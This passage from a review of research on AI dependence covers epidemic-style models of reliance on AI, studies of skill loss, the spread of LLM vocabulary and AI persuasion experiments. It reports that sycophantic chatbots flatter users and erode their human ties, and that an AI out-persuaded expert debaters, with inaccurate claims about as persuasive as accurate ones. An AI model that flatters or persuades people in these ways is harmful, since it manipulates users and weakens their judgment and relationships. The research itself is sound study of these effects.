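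The 75% in the example also includes people who use AI without depending on it. Suppose that each month 2% of autonomous users become dependent and 6% of dependent users regain their autonomy. These two flows balance when there are three autonomous users for every dependent one, so if 75% of the population uses AI, about 19% of the population is dependent. If only 1% of dependent users regain their autonomy each month, there are two dependent users for every autonomous one, and half of the population is dependent. The mass dependence that Solé and Ruffini warn of therefore follows from a jump in use only if users become dependent at a faster rate than they recover.

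### The competence curve

Solé and his colleagues also warn of "abrupt losses in cognitive competence". In the reduced example, the jump in the number of users would cause such a loss only if we also assume that using AI makes people less competent. Suppose that average competence is 100 when nobody uses AI and that each user loses 40% of theirs. When the share of users jumps to 75%, the average falls to 70. But if AI acts as scaffolding and makes each user 10% better at working unaided, the same jump abruptly raises the average to 107.5.

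News Millenium reports that the researchers call the decline in competence an illustrative assumption, not a general conclusion about LLMs. They accept that people who use AI as scaffolding might keep or improve their abilities. A graph of falling competence in such a model is therefore not evidence that AI makes people less able.

### When AI replaces human support

Wang models a different kind of dependence from Solé. Casual users occasionally ask an AI for advice, reassurance or social feedback. For dependent users, AI is the main source of support or a substitute for other people. A person could be dependent in this sense without losing any skill that Solé would test for.

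The protective factor in Wang's model is relational capital, an index from 0 to 1 of how much available, trusted and satisfying human support people have. Wang cites research finding that sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users and agree with them, made people feel understood but made later contact with humans feel like more effort and less satisfying. That suggests a loop in which people with little human support turn to AI, and their reliance on AI then weakens the support they have left.

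Let e be the share of casual users, a the share of dependent users, and h = 1 − e − a the share who rely mainly on other people. R is relational capital, and not the recovered group or a reproduction number. The three equations are:

de/dt = Λ(R)(e + a)h − (κ + δ)e

da/dt = κe − Γ(R)a

dR/dt = ρh(1 − R) − σ(a + θe)R

The first equation tracks casual users. People join this group through the influence of existing users and leave it by becoming dependent, at rate κ (kappa), or by returning to human support, at rate δ (delta). The next equation tracks the dependent group, which casual users join and members leave at rate Γ (capital gamma). The last tracks relational capital, which people who rely on each other rebuild at rate ρ (rho) and AI users erode at rate σ (sigma). A casual user erodes it θ (theta) times as much as a dependent one, where θ is between 0 and 1.

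Two of these rates depend on relational capital:

Λ(R) = β₀ + β₁(1 − R)

Γ(R) = γ₀ + γ₁R

As human ties weaken, the adoption pressure Λ rises from β₀ to β₀ + β₁ and the rate of leaving dependence falls from γ₀ + γ₁ to γ₀. Weak ties thus draw more people into AI use and make it harder for dependent people to stop depending on it.

Wang's invasion number is a reproduction number for AI use. It is the number of new users that one user brings in when almost everyone still relies on other people, first while using AI casually and then, in some cases, while dependent on it:

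invasion number = Λ/(κ + δ) + [κ/(κ + δ)] × Λ/Γ

In an example with monthly rates, adoption pressure is 0.2 with strong ties and 0.4 with none. Casual users become dependent at a rate of 0.1 and return to human support at 0.3, so casual use lasts 2.5 months on average and one casual user in four becomes dependent. Dependent users leave at a rate of 0.4 with strong ties but only 0.05 with none.

| | Strong ties (R = 1) | No ties (R = 0) |
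|---|---|---|
| New users during casual use | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average length of dependence | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| New users during dependence, allowing for the one-in-four chance of it | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| Invasion number | 0.625 | 3.0 |

When people have strong ties, a small group of AI users shrinks because each user brings in fewer than one other person. Without ties, each user brings in three, mostly because dependence lasts eight times as long. The number each user brings in, called the invasion number, equals 1 when relational capital is about 0.57.

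### Why an invasion number of 3 does not prove a trap

Wang uses "trap" to mean a stable state of high reliance that coexists with the healthy one. An invasion number that is below 1 with strong ties and above 1 with no ties makes a trap possible, but doesn't prove that one exists, because the figure of 3.0 applies only if the ties stay broken. In the model, people rebuild their ties, so a trap exists only if reliance on AI is high enough to keep those ties weak.

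If relational capital fell to 0.25, reliance on AI would settle at about 34% of the population (20% casual and 14% dependent). If casual use is half as damaging as dependence, and AI use erodes human ties at the same rate as human contact rebuilds them (σ = ρ), relational capital would then climb back towards 0.73. That is well above 0.57, so reliance on AI would die out, and the model has no trap with these numbers.

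If AI use erodes ties ten times as fast as human contact rebuilds them, relational capital would instead head towards 0.22, which is lower than where it started. The model then has a stable trap, in which relational capital is about 0.12, about 23% of people use AI casually and about 25% depend on it. The trap exists only if erosion is at least 8.3 times as fast as rebuilding. The invasion numbers are 0.625 and 3.0 in both cases, because their formula doesn't include σ or ρ.

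Wang proves that if the invasion number is below 1 even when people have no social ties, reliance on AI dies out from any starting point, because even complete isolation would not make it self-sustaining.

### Backward bifurcation

In Wang's numerical example, the invasion number is 0.85 with strong ties and about 13.4 with none. There is a trap even though erosion and rebuilding are equally fast. In the trap, 48% of people are dependent, 26% are casual users, and relational capital is 0.29. The population returns to normal if a few people start to use AI for support, but a large enough shock moves it into the trap. Wang's examples of shocks include the sudden release of a highly personalised sycophantic AI and the local collapse of human support.

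A bifurcation is a point at which a system's possible long-run states change. In an ordinary epidemic model, this happens when the reproduction number passes 1, and just above 1 only a very small level of infection can sustain itself. In a backward bifurcation, a high level of infection can sustain itself even when the reproduction number is below 1. In Wang's example, the trap first appears when the invasion number with strong ties reaches about 0.69.

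This is another case of hysteresis. If the invasion number rose above 1 and the population fell into the trap, lowering the number to 0.9 would not get people out. It would have to fall below 0.69. An official who checked only whether the number was above 1 would miss the danger between 0.69 and 1, where large disturbances persist even though small ones fade.

How worrying this is depends on the numbers Wang chose. Casual users become dependent at a rate of one third and stop using AI at a rate of 0.15, so about 69% of them eventually become dependent. When ties disappear, adoption pressure more than triples and dependence lasts ten times as long. The example proves that the equations can produce a trap, but it doesn't show whether people's actual habits would. The earlier example, in which a quarter of casual users become dependent, needs much faster erosion to produce a trap.

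Wang then connects many groups, each of which might be a classroom, a workplace or an online community. The illustration has two clusters of 15 groups with three weak links between them. When the groups don't influence each other, the invasion number is 0.85 and a small amount of AI use in one group dies away. Influence between groups raises the number to about 1.13, and nearly all the groups end up in the trap.

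The result is less surprising given that the links add exposure to AI users on top of what people already get within their own groups, raising the total adoption pressure by about a third. Wang acknowledges that if all the groups are equally connected and change in step, the network has the same effect as higher adoption pressure in a single population. Each link also adds to the pressure independently, as in a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, three weak links might not be enough to spread adoption between the clusters.

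### What each model assumes

Wang assumes that only existing users bring in new ones, so if nobody uses AI for support, nobody ever starts. The model has no term for a company that puts a companion chatbot on millions of phones at once. Wang also assumes that casual and dependent users are equally good at bringing in others, and that people who leave dependence go straight back to human support rather than becoming casual users. But someone who no longer depends on a chatbot might well still ask it for advice now and then.

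The cognitive virus model allows for that sort of partial recovery, since a dependent person can regain autonomy. Its weak points are its single transmission rate and the form it assumes for social support for independent thinking. If that support were only proportional, or if schools and employers responded to widespread AI use by rewarding unaided work, the argument for a tipping point would be much weaker.

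Neither model is fitted to data. Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), a glossary entry, describes the transitions in the Solé model as illustrative dynamics, not measurements of a population, and KopalniaWiedzy.pl points out that the work includes no experiment on skill loss. Wang used no data and set the baseline adoption pressure to make the invasion number 0.85. Wang suggests that researchers could estimate the rates by repeatedly asking the same people about their AI use, their loneliness and how satisfying they find human company.

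Measuring how often people give up AI in groups with different proportions of users would help test the cognitive virus model. With the rates in the reduced example, the squared and proportional versions predict similar quitting rates when 90% of the group is independent (0.42 and 0.46 a month), but the gap is wider when half the group is independent (0.2 and 0.3 a month). Records from a few hundred users could distinguish the two versions, provided that people in heavy-use groups were not keener on AI to begin with. Testing for hysteresis is harder because it requires a place where the pressure to use AI has risen and then fallen, such as a company that made an assistant compulsory for a year and then dropped the rule.

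## Does AI use spread between people, and does it erode their skills?

Solé and Ruffini assume that people who use AI lead others to use it, and that some of those users lose skills. Other researchers have collected evidence on both assumptions. The evidence on spread comes mostly from workplaces, and the evidence on skills comes mostly from short experiments.

### What an adoption curve can show

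Marketing researchers were trying to separate imitation from advertising long before chatbots existed. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed a model of when people first buy a new product and tested it on sales of eleven durable goods. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, which works on people regardless of how many others have bought. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows with the number of buyers. This is the mixture of a contaminated well and infectious patients from earlier, with p in place of α and q in place of β, except that nobody recovers. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* derives the solution, starting from no buyers at time zero:

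F(t) = p(e^((p + q)t) − 1) / (p·e^((p + q)t) + q)

Across many products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values, 3.6% of eventual buyers have the product after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. The curve is S-shaped, and sales peak after about six years. Outside influence accounts for (p/q) × ln(1 + q/p) of all purchases, or about 21%, and imitation accounts for the other 79%.

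However, a common source that grows stronger can produce the same curve without imitation. Suppose advertising persuades people who don't have the product at a rate that starts at 3% a year and rises to 16% by the fifth year and 34% by the tenth. If the rate rises along the right path, sales will match the Bass curve exactly, so nobody could tell from sales data alone which explanation is right.

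A falling price can have a similar effect. Suppose the most that people would pay for an AI subscription follows a bell curve with a mean of $20 a month and a standard deviation of $5. If the price starts at $30 and falls by $5 a year, about 2% of people subscribe at first, then 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the general version of this argument.

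Fitting the Bass model to sales therefore gives a value for q even when causes other than imitation drive the growth. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* fits it to iPhone sales from 2007 to 2016 and gets a p of 0.0018 and a q of 0.115 per quarter. Taken literally, those numbers mean that imitation was behind more than 90% of sales. But Apple was also releasing better phones and selling them in more countries, and many buyers were replacing an old iPhone.

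Van den Bulte and Lilien show how badly this can mislead researchers. A study from the 1950s followed doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline, and sociologists treated it for decades as a standard example of social contagion. But the original researchers had left out marketing. Lederle, the drug's first manufacturer, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising data, the contagion effect disappeared.

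The doctors' own accounts give a little more support to contagion. When asked what had originally influenced them, 57% credited sales representatives and only 7% credited colleagues, but colleagues were the most common final source of information before they adopted the drug. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) also found contagion in a real market after controlling for marketing, and this contagion was related to how heavily the earlier adopters used the product.

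### Friends who would have adopted anyway

Max Weber pointed out that when it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time without imitating each other. Friends and colleagues are often exposed to the same conditions too. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes this shared environment from homophily, the tendency of people who are already similar to become friends. Two programmers might start using an AI assistant in the same week because their employer bought it (shared environment) or because the love of gadgets that made them friends also led them both to try it (homophily).

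Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated how much difference this makes. They studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for five months after Yahoo launched a mobile app called Go. The app looked very contagious. The share of friends who used Go was five times as high among adopters as among non-adopters, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

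They then matched each person who had a friend on Go with someone who had no friend on Go but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as age, phone and browsing habits. In the first two weeks, people with a friend on Go were nine times as likely to adopt it as random users, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Methods that ignored similarity between friends overestimated peer influence by 300–700%. Among adopters who had a friend on Go, influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions, and the true share may be lower because friends can be alike in ways that Yahoo didn't record.

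An error of that size can change whether a model predicts an epidemic. If a researcher counted 1.6 new AI users for each existing one, but half of them would have started anyway, the reproduction number would be 0.8, too low for the habit to sustain itself by contagion alone.

Aral and colleagues also found that ignoring similarity made each extra friend on Go seem more influential than the one before. When they compared similar people, each extra friend had the same effect or a smaller one. The tipping point in the cognitive virus model depends on this kind of disproportionate effect among independent people. Someone looking for it in survey data could easily mistake similarity for it, since groups in which nearly everyone avoids AI are probably also the ones whose members are most alike.

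Better statistics can't always solve the problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on who knows whom and who does what generally can't separate similarity from influence without strong assumptions. They also show that influence can be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. If a few accountants took up AI by chance and other accountants copied them, a researcher might conclude that AI is especially suited to accounting.

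### How people start using AI

More than a billion people use AI as of December 2026. ChatGPT alone reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its November 2022 release, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three quarters of knowledge workers used LLMs at work. These figures don't show how people started using AI.

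The best evidence on whether AI use spreads between peers comes from the Microsoft study that Henley summarises, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). The researchers used company records to see which software engineers tried Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. The records cover everyone who could have tried the tool, so the researchers could compare engineers who adopted it with those who did not. They compared engineers within the same week and the same broad division, and allowed for seniority, years at the company, coding activity and earlier use of AI.

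| Colleagues who had used the tool in the previous two weeks | Increase in odds of trying it | Increase in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | 216% | 66% |
| The engineer's own manager | 82% | 22% |
| At least a quarter of regular code reviewers | 54% | Similar to the increase in trying it |

If 2% of engineers with no such colleagues tried the tool in a given week, the 216% increase in odds in the first row would bring that to about 6%. "Continuing" means using the tool on at least five of the first fourteen days.

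Henley calls these habits "contagious", but Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work together.

The order of the rows also doesn't quite fit contagion. Engineers who regularly review each other's code have direct contact about their work, so one might expect the strongest association among them. Instead, it is with the wider group who share a senior manager, including people an engineer may rarely work with. If that manager encouraged the whole group to try the tool, the results would look like this, and comparing engineers within a broad division wouldn't remove the effect. But people may also learn about tools more in group meetings and chats than in code review, in which case the stronger association with the wider group could still come from social influence.

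Employers can change which AI tools people use without any contagion. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' licences for Claude Code, a rival tool, and directed them to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues stopped collecting data before then because those engineers would have looked like voluntary adopters. Usage figures alone could have made a management decision look like spread from person to person.

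The kind of work people do also matters. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that in European workplaces, people are much more likely to use generative AI if their occupation involves tasks it can do, even after allowing for country, industry, skills and computer use. Since people know many others in their own line of work, this difference between occupations would produce clusters of AI users even if nobody influenced anyone. Imitation within occupations could explain some of the pattern, but not why use is higher in occupations whose tasks are better suited to AI.

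Companies also build AI into products people already have, so people can start using it without picking up the habit from someone else. When Oh and colleagues asked people to give up LLMs for four days, they offered those who struggled two browser extensions to help them avoid AI, one called "Bye Bye, Google AI".

A randomised experiment could separate these causes, but the closest attempt had too few AI users to do so. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which describes a workplace experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, tests whether the tool changed people's work more when more of their close colleagues also had licences. Even in the half of workers with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, and many workers had just one licensed close colleague. If people change their habits only after several colleagues do, this experiment could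 easily have missed the effect.

Peers probably influence AI use, because experiments such as Centola's health forum show peer influence on other behaviour and people say they feel it with AI. One graduate student in the withdrawal study said even their professor told them to use an LLM to get paperwork over with. But there is still no good estimate of how many new users each AI user creates, and peer influence could be much weaker than the raw associations suggest.

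### Working without AI after using it

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, primed with the correct solution, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

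| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large because the researchers excluded people who failed to solve at least three of the first twelve problems, and the AI could solve those problems for anyone. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which kept weaker participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. On a three-question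 test, a gap of 6 points is about one extra unsolved problem for every six people.

Some of the gap in the second experiment could reflect missed practice rather than the loss of an existing skill. The control group had just worked through eleven problems without AI, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. Participants also earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so those who had just lost access to AI may simply have had less patience with a dull task.

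The results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the later problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised. Those who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Not using the AI can't have made them that much better than people who never had it, so they were probably more able or motivated to begin with, even though the earlier test showed no significant difference.

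Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of AI use, so their experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. They cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses in undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive teaching program over ten years. Study time on problems that AI could easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and students later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Both results are evidence that people learn less when AI does the work, but not that they lose skills they already have.

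The study of endoscopists comes closer to testing whether people lose skills, because its subjects were already skilled. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

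This would be a serious loss if the AI caused it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never worked with AI, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could have caused some of the fall. The AI was also an image-recognition system. The study may be a good guide to what happens when people stop watching carefully because they rely on a machine, but it is weaker evidence about writing or reasoning with an LLM.

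*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), received far more attention than its evidence justifies. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays, some with ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE*, ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered less of what they had written. The researchers called this "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that final session, and some of them had not used ChatGPT in the earlier ones.

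Lower brain activity while using a tool does not measure lost ability. A person who takes the lift has a slower pulse than one who takes the stairs, but this doesn't show that the lift has damaged their heart. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also argue for a more conservative reading. The poor recall is even less surprising, since people tend to forget text they did not compose.

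Oh and colleagues asked heavy LLM users to stop. Ten people in South Korea, six of them students, went without LLMs for four working days, wrote 200 diary entries and then gave interviews. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One junior developer described themself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

The researchers did not test participants' skills, and they had chosen people whose questionnaire scores indicated dependence. Oh and colleagues warn against treating the participants' difficulties as lost skill, since they had arranged their work around instant help. One student said she had never done a certain coding task without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn. She is dependent in the ordinary sense, but she has not lost anything that counts under Solé's definition. Participants also said that when they stopped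 using ChatGPT, they understood their work better and it felt more like their own.

### When AI teaches

The same technology can affect students quite differently if it makes them do the work. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. All then took an exam without help.

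The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who used it did 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the exam. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that design matters. However, students who used the tutor scored only about as well on the exam as those who had used no AI, despite doing far better in practice.

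Other trials have found learning gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. The tutor worked from solutions written by the instructors and took students through them one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, according to tests they took without it. They took these tests straight after each lesson, so the trial, like the experiments by Liu and colleagues, measured only short-term effects.

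A World Bank team led by Martín De Simone (2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided them. These students later scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a written test than students not in the programme. Some of that gain may come from the extra hours with a teacher, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that regular LLM use generally erodes people's skills.

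These trials and the results for hint users support Solé and Ruffini's distinction between scaffolding and substitution. They also mean that the share of AI users who lose skills depends heavily on what people ask for. A chatbot that teaches well can still do harm on balance if most people use it to avoid learning. When Liu and colleagues let people use the AI however they liked, more than twice as many asked mainly for answers as asked for hints. The participants had little reason to learn fractions, though, and a student with an exam next week might choose differently.

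### Offloading beliefs

A person can also hand over the work of deciding what to believe. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading and give three conditions for it:

1. The person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and continues to guide them in other situations.

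In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an LLM where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a posh supermarket, and the newcomer shops there for months and comes to seem posh to others. On reflection, the newcomer would have preferred ALDI, which is cheaper. If the LLM had compared the two shops' prices and quality and the newcomer had then decided, that would be ordinary cognitive offloading, because the AI only did the research. More generally, they distinguish delegating an inquiry from giving up the final say.

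Guingrich and colleagues present the three conditions as jointly necessary, but later say that a case may qualify when it meets only the first two. Anyone counting cases would need to settle whether the third is required, since many people act on an AI's suggestion once and forget it. The conditions would also cover a newcomer who took the same advice from a neighbour. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an LLM generates and frames a belief instead of passing on one it holds, but a good teacher also combines ideas in ways students would not have managed alone.

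Belief offloading requires neither a loss of skill nor contagion between people. A doctor might be able to assess a new diet and still believe in it because a chatbot recommended it. Guingrich and colleagues use "contagion" to mean the way one belief changes others within the same person's mind, as when trusting a news source leads someone to believe its stories. If an update to a popular chatbot shifted the beliefs of millions of users at once, they would have been influenced by a common source, not by each other. Guingrich and colleagues' work is conceptual and includes no data, and they list the spread of offloaded beliefs through social networks as a question for future research.

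### Recovery and the spread of dependence

An epidemic model of dependence also needs a recovery rate, and none of these studies measured one. Measuring it would mean finding people whose skills had declined, having them stop using AI and testing them again weeks or months later. Oh and colleagues had people stop but didn't test their skills, while Liu and colleagues tested skills but didn't follow people afterwards. Little is known about prevention either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, notes that no study has traced which habits prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

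There is also no direct evidence that one person's dependence makes another's more likely. The Microsoft data measure use of a tool, not dependence on it. Other researchers have proposed that AI use could reinforce itself within one person. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work seem slower and harder than before, so people turn to AI again. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a similar cycle, proposed after a survey of 299 science and engineering students, in which delegating work to AI weakens skills and weaker skills lead to more delegation. Either cycle could make a person dependent even if everyone around them avoided AI.

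Comments from a few heavy AI users in the withdrawal study hint that dependence might spread socially, though these are only impressions. Participants disliked asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, and one feared looking like a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. Another comment was that people would discuss things more if the withdrawal lasted a year. If colleagues stop helping each other, those who want to work without AI may find it harder, which is roughly what Solé has in mind.

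A company introducing an AI assistant could test whether some employees' use of it erodes their colleagues' skills. It would give the assistant to most members of some randomly chosen teams and to nobody in the others, and test everyone's unaided work before and after. If the people left without the assistant in the first group of teams became worse at unaided work than people in the teams with no AI, their colleagues' use would be the likely cause. The company could then switch the assistant off for a month and repeat the tests to get a first estimate of how quickly skills return.

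## Do AI-made words and opinions pass from person to person?

To spread like a disease, a chatbot's output must reach a reader, change what that reader says or does, and then pass from the reader to someone else. Only the last step is contagion. Researchers have learned a good deal about how AI changes the people who use it, but much less about what those people pass on.

### How "delve" got into podcasts

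Hiromu Yakura and colleagues posted a study of AI and speech in 2024 and have since enlarged it. The current version, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, uses 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They chose speech because writers can paste in words they would never say. To avoid scripted speech, they kept only episodes with real back-and-forth between speakers, and trained a classifier to recognise unscripted talk, using ratings from people who had listened for hesitations and repetitions.

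To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models polish scientific abstracts written by people, and compared the two versions. If p is the share of abstracts that contain a word, its "GPT score" is:

score = ln[p_GPT/(1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human/(1 − p_human)]

A word that appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the polished versions scores about 3.2. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so polishing multiplied its odds of appearing by more than fifty.

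Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so a rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not prove much by itself. Yakura and colleagues therefore compared each word with a weighted average of other words whose use had followed almost the same path for the previous six years. They excluded close synonyms from this comparison group, along with words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely, because ChatGPT might have changed their use too. They also removed false matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift in the count for "swift".

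| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the comparison | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The rise is clearest in science and technology. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores in that category, 28 became more common relative to their comparisons and 8 became less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on any of 28 earlier dates, they found no such rise. This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how people talk, at least on podcasts. Use of "delve" later declined, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common.

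### Did people catch the words from each other?

The podcasts don't show whether a speaker got a word from ChatGPT or from another person. Yakura and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's words may have spread from science and technology to the general public. But the smaller rise in sports and business podcasts could also mean that those podcasters used ChatGPT less, or for different things.

An experiment by the same team shows that direct exposure to a chatbot is enough to change people's word choice. A chatbot described pictures to 496 people in a guessing game, and the researchers randomly assigned which of two synonyms it used for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd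 about the chatbot's vocabulary. Thousands of podcasters could therefore have picked up "delve" from chatbots rather than from each other, although the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts longer than a few minutes.

These figures can also roughly illustrate how a word might pass along a chain of speakers. The chatbot's choice of word changed how often its partner used that word by 35 percentage points. If people copy each other as readily as they copied the chatbot, and in proportion to how often they hear a word, the effect would be about 12 points for that person's next partner and about 4 points for the partner after that. The preference would soon fade unless people kept hearing the word from AI or had some other reason to like it. Real people talk to many others, so this is not an estimate of the word's reproduction number.

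Yakura and colleagues simulated how words spread among 2,000 speakers who usually copy a neighbour's choice of word. They then added a "hub", representing a chatbot, which never changes its word and talks directly to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The hub's word also became more common among speakers with no link to the hub. But the simulation assumes that people copy their neighbours, so it shows only how far a chatbot's words could spread if that assumption is true.

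The later fall in people's use of "delve" is more informative. It began around when GPT-4o became free to use in 2024. GPT-4o still overused the word, but much less than GPT-3.5 had, and GPT-5 used it less than human writers do. If each speaker had passed "delve" to more than one other person, its use should have kept growing even as the models used it less.

A weaker source can't explain why people ended up saying "delve" less than they would have if ChatGPT had never existed. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word once it became notorious as a sign of AI. That stigma would also have stopped any spread between people, so the fall doesn't rule out some earlier contagion. The belief that "delve" sounds like AI may even have been more contagious than the word itself, although news coverage was also a shared source of that belief.

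### Is everyone starting to write alike?

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that LLMs are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more uniform. When LLMs polished Reddit posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to tell an author's politics, personality, gender or age from the writing. According to the review, LLMs also tend to express the views of Western, liberal, well-off and highly educated men, and they often fall back on stereotypes when a user asks them to write as someone else. Another concern is that the explicit, step-by-step reasoning that works well for LLMs may crowd out more intuitive ways of solving problems.

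The evidence is strongest for text that an LLM has written or edited. If a hundred students have the same chatbot polish their essays, the essays will be similar even if the students still think as differently as before. The essays would be just as similar if the students had never met, so the similarity isn't a sign of contagion. Sourati and colleagues describe this situation, in which huge numbers of people rely on the same few models.

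People also seem to resist AI-like writing. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) compared Discord chat messages and computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release with those written after it. Text counted as AI-like if a modern LLM could easily predict it but a smaller model trained only on older text could not. By the middle of 2023, this measure had risen by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. It then fell from its peak by 18% and 12%, which would put both almost back where they started.

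Individual users differed widely from these averages. Of 2,100 Discord users, 18% came to write more like an AI, while 21% kept or strengthened a style unlike an AI's. Another 41% wrote more about AI but mostly kept their own style, and the rest fitted no group. Doshi and Li can't tell whether users whose writing became more AI-like had absorbed the style or were pasting in AI text. Still, the rise and fall resembles that of "delve" and is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI style simply spreads through a passive population.

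### How much can AI change an opinion?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. People rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

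| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The human experts competed for cash prizes and had at least a few days' notice, and the debaters included four world champions. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence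 for professional canvassers.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

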